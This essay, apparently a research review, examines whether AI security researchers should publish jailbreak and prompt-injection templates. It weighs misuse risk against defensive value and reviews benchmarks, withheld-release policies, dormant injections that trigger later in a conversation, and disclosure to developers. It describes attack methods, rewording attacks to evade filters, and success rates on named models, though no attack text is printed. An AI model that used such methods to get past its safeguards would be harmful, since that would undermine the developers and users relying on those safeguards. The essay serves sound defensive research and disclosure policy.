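Attack templates differ from software exploits when it comes to fixes, because a template that a model has learned to resist may work again after someone rewords it. An organization can check whether it has installed a patch, but it has no equivalent check for whether its model has become immune to a kind of attack. Estimates of how much published exploits increase attacks therefore don't apply directly to templates.

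### Why misuse of a released template could go unnoticed

Software researchers share a catalogue that numbers each flaw, so they can compare the date when someone published an exploit with records of attacks on the same flaw. Attack templates have no equivalent in general use. GCG has 29 names, which makes it hard to follow even that one method through the research literature, and it is harder still to trace a particular text from a benchmark to a crime.

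First, somebody has to see the text, which is unlikely if the attacker used a downloaded model. The victim of a prompt injection may notice only that data has gone missing. Then an investigator has to recognize the text, which is difficult if the attacker used a model to reword it, and publish the finding.

Google's May report describes criminals who had planned a large attack using a previously unknown flaw. The style of their code convinced Google Threat Intelligence Group that they had used an AI model. Google did not believe the model was Gemini, but it did not identify the model or say whether the criminals had needed a jailbreak.

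The absence of reported misuse is weak evidence that a release is harmless. Suppose criminals carry out 20 attacks in a year with a benchmark's templates, and each attack has a 2% chance of leading to a public report that names the benchmark. The chance of no reports is then 67%. With 200 attacks it falls to about 2%, so an absence of reports would be good evidence against misuse on that scale. But if each attack had only a 0.1% chance of leading to such a report, the chance of no reports from 200 attacks would be 82%.

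A staggered release would give better evidence. An author with 100 templates could publish 50 chosen at random and hold back the rest for six months, while developers searched their records for close matches to both groups. Random selection would help keep the best templates, which attract the most attention, from being concentrated in one group. If matches rose only for the published half, the release would be the likely cause. The test would still miss heavily reworded templates and attacks on private copies of models, and developers would have to exclude the many matches from other researchers running the benchmark.

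## What defenders gain from public templates

In the added-harm formula, the harm that defenders prevent because of a release counts in its favor. How much they prevent depends on who would use the templates and how. Saban lists several uses for CUA-Handcrafted, such as testing new models, checking that safety training still works after an update, and providing a baseline for automated attacks to beat. Researchers also want to reproduce published results, and developers could train models on the templates. These uses help different people, and only some require the exact text to be public.

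### Checking a system before and after an update

A small firm with no security team can use a ready-made set of templates as a cheap test, and any working templates would do. Saban estimates that an episode on a frontier model costs 10 to 50 cents, so running all 56 templates once would cost about $6 to $28.

However, Saban's software runs a chosen model on eight mock websites and does not test the firm's own assistant. The firm learns how the model behaves on those sites, which any researcher could also find out, but nothing about its own filters or what the assistant can do with the company's mail. To learn that, the firm would have to plant the templates in a test mailbox or on its own pages, which takes some skill.

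Maiorano's test comes closer to what a firm without a security team needs. A scanner sends 17 attack probes to an application's own web address and finishes in about 90 seconds. On a mock application with no defences, it recorded 40 failures. Six remained when Maiorano added only limits on spending and request rates. All six came from a list of the agent's tools that anyone could open without logging in. Such a firm can act on a result like this because it shows which control is missing.

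A good result is much less informative than a bad one. A filter that recognized eight patterns of wording removed every jailbreak failure in this test, yet it blocked only a fifth of the jailbreaks in Maiorano's larger set and even fewer after rewording. The application with only spending and rate limits did nothing to block jailbreaks, but it also showed no jailbreak failures because its rate limit cut off the scanner. A firm that didn't know this might conclude that the application was safe.

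A regression is a weakness that appears or returns after an update, and a company needs to run the same attack texts each time to catch one. Regressions do happen. For example, OpenAI's robustness score against known attacks fell between GPT-5.4-thinking and GPT-5.5. A developer can detect them with its own private collection, but a public set gives a small firm a similar check when its supplier replaces the underlying model.

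The check detects large changes more reliably than small ones. If an update raises the success rate from zero to 5%, and attempts are independent, running each of 56 templates once has a 94% chance of producing at least one success. If the rate rises only to 1%, the chance is 43%.

### Reproducing published results

Researchers who want to repeat an experiment need the exact text most. Saban rewrote several published attacks from descriptions, and the rewritten versions' failure doesn't show that the originals would fail. VPI-Bench was easier to repeat because its attack pages were online, and Saban ran the original pages on newer models for about $10. Those models took even a first step towards the attacker's goal in 12% of episodes. The original study reported complete success in 51% to 100% of cases on two older Claude models, depending on the website. Because the wording was the same,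 most of that difference probably comes from the models.

Saban also audited six studies of attacks on computer-using agents: RL-Hammer, WASP, RedTeamCUA, the web-agent studies TRAP and MUZZLE, and a study of malicious pop-ups. For each, Saban recorded whether the target model was still available in April 2026 and whether the researchers had released their optimized attack texts or the attacker model that writes them.

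| Study | Target model still available | Attack texts or attacker model released | Reproducible, according to Saban |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | One of two, as a legacy model | No | Only with its attacker model |
| WASP | No | No | No |
| TRAP | Some | No | Partly |
| RedTeamCUA | One of two | No | No |
| MUZZLE | Some | No | Partly |
| Pop-ups | Yes, as a legacy model | Partly | Partly |

Saban concludes that four of the six combine a retired target with unreleased attack texts, so nobody can fully reproduce their headline success rates. That count looks too high, because only WASP clearly meets both conditions in Saban's own table. TRAP and MUZZLE used several models, some of which are still available. Saban is inconsistent about RedTeamCUA's two targets, listing one as unavailable but writing elsewhere that both remain accessible, and in a third place that Anthropic had retired the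 whole Claude 3 family, which includes one of them. The entry for RL-Hammer is also doubtful, since Saban mentions a released attacker model, which should have made the entry a "yes".

The audit is more convincing about the texts than about the models. According to Saban, none of the six research teams released a complete set of texts. Publishing them would not make a retired model available again, however. Saban had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the target in two of the audited studies, but Anthropic withdrew it first.

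Saban recommends that researchers publish either their full optimized texts or the attacker model. Without one or the other, a reader can't easily tell whether a high success rate reflects a strong attack or lenient scoring, and a developer can't check whether its next model resists the same attack. But publishing the optimized texts would also release working attacks. Saban defends the release of CUA-Handcrafted on the grounds that its templates fail on frontier models, and that argument doesn't apply to an attack that succeeded 98% of the time on its target.

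An attacker model carries a further risk because someone who has it can generate new attacks and aim them at other systems, while a developer can train its system to resist a fixed list of attacks. Fewer people could misuse an attacker model, though, because running one takes more skill and computing power than pasting a template.

Saban's own small search shows how closely the benefit and the risk are linked. It used public code from AutoInject, an automated attack. The full version requires the user to train an attacker model first, which Saban could not afford on a $25 budget, so Saban ran a simpler search, which found nothing. A published attacker model would have allowed a far more informative test, but it would also have spared a criminal with the same budget from having to train one.

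Saban's proposal goes too far as a general rule. A few independent reviewers with access to the templates could verify a success rate without publication. Publication is easier to defend once the templates no longer work on any widely used system, but by then developers need them less. The reasons for and against publication are both strongest for a new attack that still works, and the decision in that case should depend on whether anyone can fix the weakness.

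Publishing the rest of a benchmark has a clearer benefit, because other researchers can find its mistakes. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) reported bugs or flawed scoring in three public benchmarks of attacks on agents and released corrected versions. One, Agent Security Bench, counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's tool, even if the tool did something harmless. The researchers needed the code and test cases to find this flaw, but withholding some of the attack wording would have made little difference.

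### Training models to resist

Training a system on public templates could protect it against people who copy them word for word, but not reliably against people who reword them. Google observed some hackers copying public jailbreaks word for word.

A developer who wants broader resistance needs examples of many attack strategies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that training on generated attacks leaves a model brittle when the examples cover too few strategies. It compares fixed templates from the AgentDojo benchmark with attacks that an automated attacker revised after seeing how the defended system responded. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the highest attack success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed templates to 41.8% with revised attacks. The rise on another small model was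 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that did very well against the fixed templates let through as many as half of the revised attacks.

There is little evidence that developers have used public templates to make deployed systems safer. In the better-documented arrangements, developers receive new attacks privately. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The organizers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models, so the companies did not need them to be published. Reflection, another AI developer, is co-sponsoring a similar contest with cash prizes to promote better models and safeguards, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Neither document includes a before-and-after test showing how much a model improved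 as a result.

Researchers use public attack sets to evaluate defences. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a filter that removes suspicious instructions from whatever an agent's tools return. On AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of attacks against GPT-4o from 57.69% to zero. They did not tune the filter to the benchmarks, so they used the public attacks only to measure the defence, not to improve it. *LLMail-Inject* went further than most by releasing all its contest data for work on defences. Researchers could use that data to improve defences, but the release does not show that anyone has done so.

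Companies seldom reveal what they train on, so the lack of documented cases of developers training on public templates is weak evidence that there are none. But the possibility that a developer might have used the templates doesn't justify a large estimate of the harm they prevented.

Training on public material can also help attackers. The full version of AutoInject trains its attacker on AgentDojo's tasks, which were built to evaluate attacks and defences. This was published research and involved the tasks more than the templates, so it is little evidence of what criminals do, but it does show that a public test environment can be used to train attackers as well as defenders.

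### What openness costs measurement

A company choosing between two models wants to know which one resists attacks better. The tester has to use comparable attacks on both models, but the company doesn't need to read them. Making the templates public may even make the comparison less reliable, because a developer can train its model on them.

Suppose one model blocks 99% of the public templates and 80% of new attacks, while another blocks 90% of each (these figures are invented). The first model scores higher on a test that uses the public templates, although it lets through twice as many new attacks.

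Maple and colleagues withhold the templates in the MLCommons benchmark partly because of the risk of misuse and partly because developers could optimize their models against them. They add that developers can also optimize against a public automated judge. A developer may even train a model to refuse anything that looks like a typical jailbreak, including harmless requests. This raises the model's score but makes it less useful, so a buyer should consider both its resistance to jailbreaks and its ability on ordinary tasks.

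Developers may train on public attacks without intending to. *Gate AI* (2026), a developer's evaluation of its own security product, warns that several public collections of prompt injections "almost certainly" appear in the training data of modern attack detectors, including the product's own. This is plausible because the collections are easy to find online. Testing on attacks written after the models' training data ends would help check this, but the evaluation leaves that test for future work.

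Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk as evidence that public tests become unreliable over time. BenchRisk, which McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, rates 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on several qualities, including longevity, which is how well a benchmark is protected against becoming unreliable. Twenty of the 26 scored 11 or less for longevity, and six of those scored zero. MLCommons' own safety benchmark, AILuminate, scored highest, at 75. ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52 in its private version and 9 in its public one.

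These scores do not measure how quickly the benchmarks actually lost their value. Experts list the ways in which a benchmark could fail and estimate how serious each would be on a scale from 0 to 1. The scheme then assumes that every failure will happen unless the benchmark's authors have taken precautions:

risk = severity × likelihood

Letting developers run a test without limit has a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1, so the risk is 0.8. Restricting the runs cuts the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk to 0.24, and the benchmark gets credit for the 0.56 reduction before the scores are rescaled. A public benchmark cannot take many of these precautions, so its low longevity score is largely a result of the scoring scheme.

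McGregor and colleagues tried to check the scores against how quickly AI systems had caught up with human performance. Only seven benchmarks had suitable data. Progress was slower on the private ARC-AGI puzzles than on the others, but the researchers considered the sample far too small to draw a conclusion. The rating is also not independent support for MLCommons' policy, because McGregor and several other BenchRisk authors worked on the jailbreak benchmark.

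The concern is still reasonable without a measured rate of decay, because a developer can train on answers it has already seen. But an author cannot use BenchRisk to predict whether a particular set of templates will remain useful for three months or three years.

Secrecy also makes it harder for defenders to test their own systems. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that a downloadable benchmark may do more for research, and they do not recommend keeping every benchmark secret. A firm can't run MLCommons' withheld jailbreaks on its own assistant. The published grades cover only eight open-weight models, tested without tools or filters, so a firm that uses a different model has no grade to consult either. AILuminate partly solves this with public practice prompts and separate, private official ones. The same split would let a small firm try some attack templates while a tester kept others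 for ranking models.

### When templates are too weak to be dangerous

A low success rate on frontier models makes a set of templates less dangerous, but also less useful for comparing those models. Suppose attacks of a certain kind succeed 0.1% of the time on one model and 2% on another. If a tester makes 70 independent attempts on each, there is about a 23% chance that every attempt fails, even though attacks succeed 20 times as often on the second model. Saban's result of no successes in 140 attempts across two models is consistent with a difference of that size.

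In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because participants could revise their attacks and made many thousands of attempts. The ranking is approximate because participants chose which of the anonymized models to attack. The organizers published only 95 of the 8,648 successful attacks. Those 95 had all worked on an open-weight Qwen model but on none of the closed models. The public set is therefore fairly safe for closed models, but it can't be used to rank those in the contest because they all resisted every attack in it.

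Easy attacks can still help a firm choose between defences that block them all, because the tests also show the defences' side effects. In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Bhagwatkar and colleagues' filter and an earlier defence called CaMeL both reduced successful attacks to zero. With no attack present, the agent completed about 74% of its tasks with the filter and 54% with CaMeL. The CaMeL figures come from the original CaMeL paper because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them.

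For current models, public templates now serve mainly as a minimum check. Saban describes the success rate of hand-written attacks as a floor. A model that fails has a weakness that people can find without an automated search, but passing doesn't rule out failure against stronger attacks. Most frontier models will pass, so the check is most informative for a new model, a small one, or an older one still in use. Attackers using the same templates are also most likely to succeed against those models.

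An author therefore can't claim both that a set of templates is harmless because systems resist it and that it will help many owners find weaknesses, unless the two claims concern different systems. The templates may well be harmless to frontier models and useful to the owners of older ones, but then the author must also include the harm to those older systems in the formula.

Whether the older systems end up safer depends on how many owners run the test and fix what they find. Suppose 1,000 firms use an older agent and a template works on 200 of them. If 100 typical firms test their agents, about 20 will discover the weakness and perhaps 15 will fix it, leaving 185 firms vulnerable. Releasing the template protects those 15 firms and adds almost no risk if attackers already had an equally good one. If they did not, the release also gives them a way to attack the other 185.

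The proportion of owners who test could easily be lower than that, because a firm that hasn't replaced its model in two years probably isn't looking for new security benchmarks. An author could reach more of these firms by adding the templates to a free scanner they already use, or by persuading the supplier of the older model to run the test and fix the weakness for all its customers. The supplier would need only a copy of the templates, not a public release.

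## How researchers decide what to release

After weighing the harm of a release against its benefit, researchers still have to decide which files to publish, who may see the rest and whom to warn first. The most systematic count of these decisions comes from a neighbouring field, where researchers build AI agents that break into computers.

### Authors who name the risk but seldom reduce it

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 in which researchers built and tested such agents. They found 35 through Scopus, a database of academic publications, and the other 19 among preprints that cite two early works in the field. They scored each paper on eleven points drawn from the 2026 rules of six security conferences and from the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to research ethics from the US Department of Homeland Security. Happe coded the papers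 and discussed hard cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the same papers, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement. This is a reasonable check, but it isn't the same as having two people code the papers independently.

The audit excludes benchmarks, so neither CUA-Handcrafted nor the MLCommons benchmark would have qualified. Its percentages apply to attack templates only by analogy, because hacking agents attack ordinary computers while templates attack AI systems. In both cases, researchers have to decide whether to publish a working tool that strangers could use.

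| What the authors reported | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Protecting the experiment, for example with an isolated test network | 91% |
| Recognizing that someone could misuse the agent | 57% |
| Publishing the code or the offensive prompts | 50% |
| Any step against misuse, including general security advice | 33% |
| A concrete step against misuse | 15% |

A concrete step could be reporting a weakness to someone who could fix it, restricting access to the code for stated security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Almost four times as many authors recognized the danger as took such a step. Most of the precautions authors took protected their own laboratories.

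The size of the gap depends on how one counts the 43% of papers that did not mention whether their code was available. Happe and Cito did not count this omission as a step against misuse. When they made every assumption in the authors' favour, 38 papers (70%) contained some countermeasure. Motive makes no difference in the added-harm formula, since an agent whose author was too busy to release it adds no more attacks than one whose author deliberately withheld it. The 15% figure therefore understates how much protection the public got, though half of the research teams still published code or prompts that an attacker could use.

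Authors who published also mentioned misuse more often (19 of 27) than those who didn't (12 of 27). Perhaps publishing prompted them to write about it. Either way, a paragraph on misuse is poor evidence that an author has been careful with the release.

In nine papers (17%), researchers reported jailbreaking a model, that is, getting past its refusals, to make it carry out the hacking. None of them reported telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see such bypasses as a by-product of their work rather than a finding. Some may also have assumed that the developer already knew about the bypass. The audit covers only the papers themselves, so it would miss a private email. But in three other papers, researchers did mention contacting developers about dangerous abilities they had observed, so such contact does sometimes get reported.

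### What conferences require

Conferences have some influence over these habits because researchers want to publish there. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of the six security conferences. In the table, "conditional" means that the organizers encourage the item but don't require it, or require it only in some circumstances.

| Item | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | EuroS&P | CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
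|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titled ethics section | Required | Required | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Analysis of who is affected | Required | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Analysis of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Required | – |
| Mitigations | Required | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Discussion of misuse | Conditional | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
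| Ethics-board review | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Coordinated disclosure | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Organizers may reject a paper that fails to comply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only 37% of the 54 papers had the titled ethics section that USENIX Security and IEEE S&P now require. Most of the papers predate this requirement, so the figure is a baseline for later comparison and not evidence that researchers broke the rules.

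Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because an author can satisfy most of them by writing more. The strictest conference, USENIX Security, requires authors to list their mitigations, but an author who has none may list the remaining risks instead. Listing them still helps, because a reviewer can challenge a written risk and ask why the paper should appear with that risk unaddressed. But none of the items in the table specifies which attack texts to hold back. The organizers leave that decision to the author and the reviewers.

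This kind of requirement leaves researchers a lot of room: Saban completed the NeurIPS checklist for an open release of all 56 templates. Happe and Cito cite an earlier study of NeurIPS impact statements, which also suggested that a norm alone does not lead researchers to deal with the harm.

Other institutions push authors towards openness. According to Maple and colleagues, JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of jailbreaks, requires people who submit an attack to release it openly so that others can reproduce the result. An author could satisfy both JailbreakBench and USENIX Security by publishing a working jailbreak and listing the harm it might do, but only JailbreakBench's rule determines whether the attack text is released.

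### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, has one of the more detailed release policies for jailbreaks. The policy covers the results and the scoring system as well as the attacks.

| Material | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | A classification of attack types and the average results for each category | The names of the specific attacks, the finished attack texts and the code |
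| Automated judge | Its stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | The models inside it, their instructions and the decision thresholds |
| Results | Each model's overall grade, and results for each kind of harm averaged over all models | Each model's results for a particular kind of harm or attack |

Maple and colleagues withhold the attacks to limit misuse and to keep developers from training on the test. Publishing them would save an attacker some trial and error, because MLCommons kept only the settings that worked best in trials. A determined attacker could still read the research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions from which MLCommons took all the attacks. Even if the attacks are well known, a developer who doesn't know which ones are in the test can't prepare for those alone.

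### Irreversible decisions and the worst realistic harm

MLCommons treats every decision to publish as irreversible, because nobody can recall a file once others have copied it. An author who withholds templates can still publish them later if the danger turns out to be small. This difference is a good reason to delay a doubtful release, provided the author expects to learn something in the meantime. It is a weaker reason to withhold templates for good, since publishing later can't help defenders who needed them this year.

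Maple and colleagues also judged the materials by their worst realistic harm rather than their typical harm. Suppose a release has a 99% chance of causing $10,000 of harm and a 1% chance of causing $5 million (these figures are invented). The expected harm is $59,900, and considering only the typical case would miss most of it, because $50,000 comes from the unlikely outcome.

A rule based on the worst case avoids that mistake, and an author can apply it without knowing that the chance is 1%. But it gives the same answer if the chance is one in a million, when the disaster adds only $5 to the expected harm. The word "realistic" has to exclude such cases, but MLCommons sets no threshold for it. If an author can estimate the probabilities even roughly, the added-harm formula is the better guide. The worst case is more useful for harms so severe and so poorly understood that any probability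 would be a guess.

For a weakness that an attack exploits, MLCommons' guidance names several things to consider:

- **Severity:** how bad the result of a successful attack would be.
- **Transferability:** whether the attack also works on other systems.
- **Scalability:** whether an attacker can repeat it cheaply many times.
- **Patchability:** whether anyone can fix the weakness, and for whom.

Transferability and scalability affect the number of successful attacks in the added-harm formula, and severity affects the loss from each. Patchability determines how long the attacks keep working. The guidance also mentions downstream consequences, but it gives no weights for these factors, so two careful people could apply it to the same templates and disagree.

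Maple and colleagues used a second list for the kinds of harm in the benchmark. It includes the scale of the harm, whether it is reversible, whether the content has a lawful use, and how skilled the likely offenders are. They also asked whether offenders lack information or material resources. A model's answer is little help to someone who already knows how to make a weapon but can't get the ingredients.

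These questions led MLCommons to different plans for two kinds of harm. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages over all models. It was equally wary about child sexual exploitation, the one category whose content has no lawful purpose. But it now expects to publish each model's results for that category in later versions, because child-safety experts advised that they would help organizations responding to such abuse. If MLCommons had considered only the worst harm, it would probably have kept those results secret.

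For now, MLCommons withholds each model's results for every kind of harm, including the milder ones, because small samples and too many errors by its automated judge make them insufficiently accurate. At a member organization's suggestion, it will publish results this sensitive only with margins of error. Researchers who release logs with their templates could adopt the same condition, since a log that wrongly marks an attack as successful on a named model may mislead defenders and damage the developer's reputation.

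The attack texts are also secret for every kind of harm, even defamation. Maple and colleagues point out that an attacker can combine any attack method with any kind of harm. A template that a tester used for defamation may work just as well with a request about weapons, so an author should judge a reusable jailbreak by the most dangerous request it could carry, rather than by the worst case in its original category. For a prompt injection, the equivalent is the most dangerous action that a vulnerable agent has permission to take.

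### What outsiders cannot check

Keeping the attack texts secret makes the results harder for outsiders to rely on. They would need the texts to test the three models that gave fewer unsafe answers under attack and see from the replies whether the models had recognized the attacks or just misunderstood them. Instead, they have to wait for MLCommons to investigate.

Errors are also harder to catch when the names of the attacks are secret. Maple and colleagues disclosed that Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models they tested, had helped generate one of the attacks. An outsider could hardly have found this overlap without knowing the attacks' names.

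MLCommons keeps the attack texts, the models' responses, the human ratings and the scoring records, and lets authorized auditors and trusted researchers examine them under agreed conditions. Maple and colleagues suggest third-party checks, secure archives and confidential appendices, arguing that verification should not depend on developers vouching for themselves.

In the more modest review reported so far, a member organization examined how MLCommons had implemented the attacks. That could well catch programming mistakes, but a member has some interest in the benchmark's success, so outsiders would have more reason to trust a reviewer with no such interest.

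A small review can be useful. If faulty software had garbled 10% of the attack texts, a reviewer who read 30 randomly chosen texts would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one garbled text. Checking whether the attacks were strong enough is much harder, because the reviewer has to know what a better attacker would have tried. Controlled review can therefore replace much of the error checking that publication would allow, but it does less to replace the many researchers who might have improved the test.

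### Small public sets and missing tools

Other authors have sought a compromise between publishing everything and publishing only results. Maiorano published a small set of 17 probes and 60 templates from the tests described earlier. The stated reasons for releasing them are that they contain no new technique, that they target mock applications and would need adapting to work on a real one, and that the release excludes the scanner that runs them.

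The first is the strongest, since another copy of a public attack adds little. The second is plausible but untested, because Maiorano's run against Gemini 2.5 Flash did not measure how many harmful answers the model gave.

Withholding the scanner offers almost no protection against misuse. Maiorano withholds it as intellectual property and reassures researchers that anyone could rerun the rewording test with about 200 lines of replacement code. An attacker could write the same code or paste in the templates by hand.

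The small size of the set doesn't limit misuse much either, and Maiorano doesn't claim that it does. The aim was to demonstrate a method, and a few dozen attacks were enough for that. A cheap model can easily reword the templates, and the release already includes 300 reworded versions. A small set does limit the variety of attacks released, but an attacker may need only one effective template.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026) withheld the attack texts from *ADVERSA*, a test of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, but not the tools. The test set an attacker model against three frontier models of early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2), and four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley argued that the exact wording could help attackers without a matching benefit for research. Researchers may still request the texts.

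The material the paper lists as released weakens this protection, because it includes the conversation logs and the attacker model, which can write new attacks. The software records the attacker's message in every round, so the logs would reveal the withheld texts unless Owiredu-Ashley removed them first.

Releasing the attacker model while keeping the attack texts secret is defensible. In the experiment, the model ran on four expensive processors, which puts it out of reach of the people who would gain most from a text they could paste. Someone with the skill and equipment to run it could probably train a similar one, since the original training took about ten hours on a single processor and drew partly on public benchmarks. The arrangement therefore keeps ready-made attacks from unskilled users and saves skilled ones a modest amount of work. However, a reader told only that the attack texts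 are secret would not infer that the model was released.

### Release on request

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) had more dangerous material. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, they studied prompt injections that stay inactive until something later in the conversation triggers them. In 30 trials on each of nine commercial agents, these attacks succeeded between 43% and 83% of the time, compared with at most 3% for a plain instruction with the same aim. The researchers also built a detector called DeFuse and a generator that can produce about 800,000 of these injections.

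The team offers the generator and the detector to vetted researchers on request. It will not release the generator or its dataset publicly until it has notified every affected company and given each a standard period to respond. The team favors sharing this material because attackers already use this kind of attack, while defenders have had no data to train against it.

The evidence for the defensive benefit is unusually direct, since few people who write attack templates can show that their material improves a defence at all. In a test with working tools, the attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time without a detector. Existing types of detector, retrained on the generator's output, cut this to between 7.5% and 8.1%. DeFuse cut it to 3.0%, at a setting meant to flag about 5% of harmless documents by mistake. In a separate test on unfamiliar wording, DeFuse caught 88% of the attacks. The researchers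 did not test it against an attacker who deliberately rewrites the text to avoid detection, so its real benefit could be much smaller.

The restriction itself is less secure. The paper includes sample attack texts and explains how the generator works, so a competent reader could build a rough copy without asking anyone. It also names the nine products and gives the attack success rate for each. It appeared as a preprint before the researchers had finished notifying the companies, so an attacker could learn which products were vulnerable before some of the companies received a warning. The researchers could have avoided this by delaying the preprint, or by leaving out the product names, until they had notified every company.

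Release on request also reaches only people who know the material exists and have time to apply for it. Universities and large security companies can do that easily, but a small firm with one overworked administrator probably won't. The makers of widely used detectors are the most important recipients, because each could protect thousands of such firms. An author who wants to help defenders without full publication would do better to send the data to those companies than to wait for them to ask.

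Controlled access also depends on vetting, for which the ethics statement sets no criteria. A strict author may turn away a capable student without a university post, while a lax one may approve anybody with a plausible email address. Each additional recipient could also leak the files. If each of 50 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking them, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 39%. Controlled access may therefore only delay publication, although a delay can still give companies time to prepare their defences.

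### Two tiers and a fingerprint

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) describes 41 ways a language model can go wrong when it relies too readily on its inputs, and includes tests on models such as GPT-4o from August and September 2025. Schwarz divided the material into two tiers. The public tier contains the procedure, the scoring rules and cleaned-up prompts. The restricted tier contains the full transcripts. Peer reviewers and the affected companies can see it in confidence, because the companies need the details to reproduce and fix the problems.

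This division suits the two groups Schwarz had in mind, but it does little for an independent researcher who doubts the results, since Schwarz doesn't automatically grant access to anyone outside those groups. That researcher could try to repeat the experiments with the public prompts, but a different result might mean only that the clean-up removed something important or that the model had changed.

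Schwarz also offers reviewers and companies a cryptographic commitment to the restricted files, usually a short string of characters that a program calculates from them. Even a tiny change to the files produces a different string. Someone who receives the string today and the files next year can repeat the calculation, and if the strings match, nobody has altered the files in between.

A match does not show that the experiments were sound. An author could drop every failed attempt, calculate the fingerprint from what remained, and still get a match. The check can detect only changes made after the author hands over the fingerprint.

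Schwarz offers the fingerprint only to people who can also request the files. Publishing it in the paper would be more useful, because it would reveal almost nothing about a large archive but would let any future auditor confirm that the author had not replaced the data. MLCommons could also publish a fingerprint of its secret attacks. Readers would then know that someone who reviewed the attacks two years later had seen the same set used to produce the published grades.

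### Coordinated disclosure without a patch

Most of these researchers had to decide whether to warn the companies whose systems they had attacked. The decision is harder than it is for ordinary software, because there may be no complete patch to wait for.

Owiredu-Ashley notified no one, reasoning that the jailbreaks relied on widely known ways of framing a request and revealed no new technical flaw. This applies the standard of software security, where researchers report new flaws. With a jailbreak, the new information may be that a particular text currently works on a particular model. Three of the four successful jailbreaks worked on the first message, and all the judges gave those answers the highest score for compliance. The developers might have wanted to know that even if they had seen the general method before. There is also some tension between withholding the exact wording and not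 notifying developers, since wording valuable enough to keep from attackers is probably worth sending to the developer.

A warning can help a good deal even without a complete fix. A hosted model's developer can search its records for the attack text, block close copies and add similar examples to its training data. A company selling an agent can require the user's approval for risky actions, which helps even if the model remains just as vulnerable. Detector makers can retrain their detectors, as the results for dormant injections suggest.

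Warning developers before publication does less to help people who run their own copies of an open-weight model. MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice before it published results for the eight open-weight models it tested. Two weeks may be enough to dispute a result or prepare a statement, but it is hardly enough to retrain and test a model. MLCommons' guidance also allows for telling developers the general kind of failure while keeping the attack texts secret. This keeps the test usable but gives developers less information for fixing the failure.

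A partial solution is to divide the templates. Suppose 40 templates work on a model. A researcher sends the developer 20 of them, chosen at random, and withholds the other 20. Two months later, none of the shared templates works, but 15 of the withheld ones still do. The developer has mostly learned to recognize the texts it received. If only two of the withheld templates still worked, the fix would be much broader. Without the withheld templates, the researcher would have seen 20 failures in both cases and might have concluded that it was safe to publish.

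It is also hard to decide when to stop waiting, because a gradual improvement in resistance doesn't provide a natural release date as a software patch does. If nine companies each have an 80% chance of dealing with a problem within three months, independently of one another, the chance that all nine will do so is 13%. An author who waits for the last of them may wait for years, and other defenders learn nothing in the meantime. Szczepaniak and colleagues avoid this by promising each company a fixed period after notification, which ends whether or not the company has fixed the problem. A fixed period also puts some pressure on slow companies, but it exposes their customers if the companies do nothing.

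It can be difficult even to work out where to report findings. According to Schwarz, large developers distinguish between faults in their infrastructure, which go to their security teams, and bad behaviour by a model. Schwarz sent the findings through the channels for feedback on models. Happe and Cito want researchers and developers to agree on a standard practice for reporting jailbreaks that gives the developer enough time to respond before the attack becomes widely known.

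Until such a practice exists, authors can at least decide separately whether to warn developers and whether to delay publication. A warning takes only an email, and it can help whenever the recipient is able to act on it. A delay keeps the templates from other defenders as well as from attackers, so it is worthwhile only if somebody will use the time. Owiredu-Ashley could have notified the three developers and published the paper on the same day.
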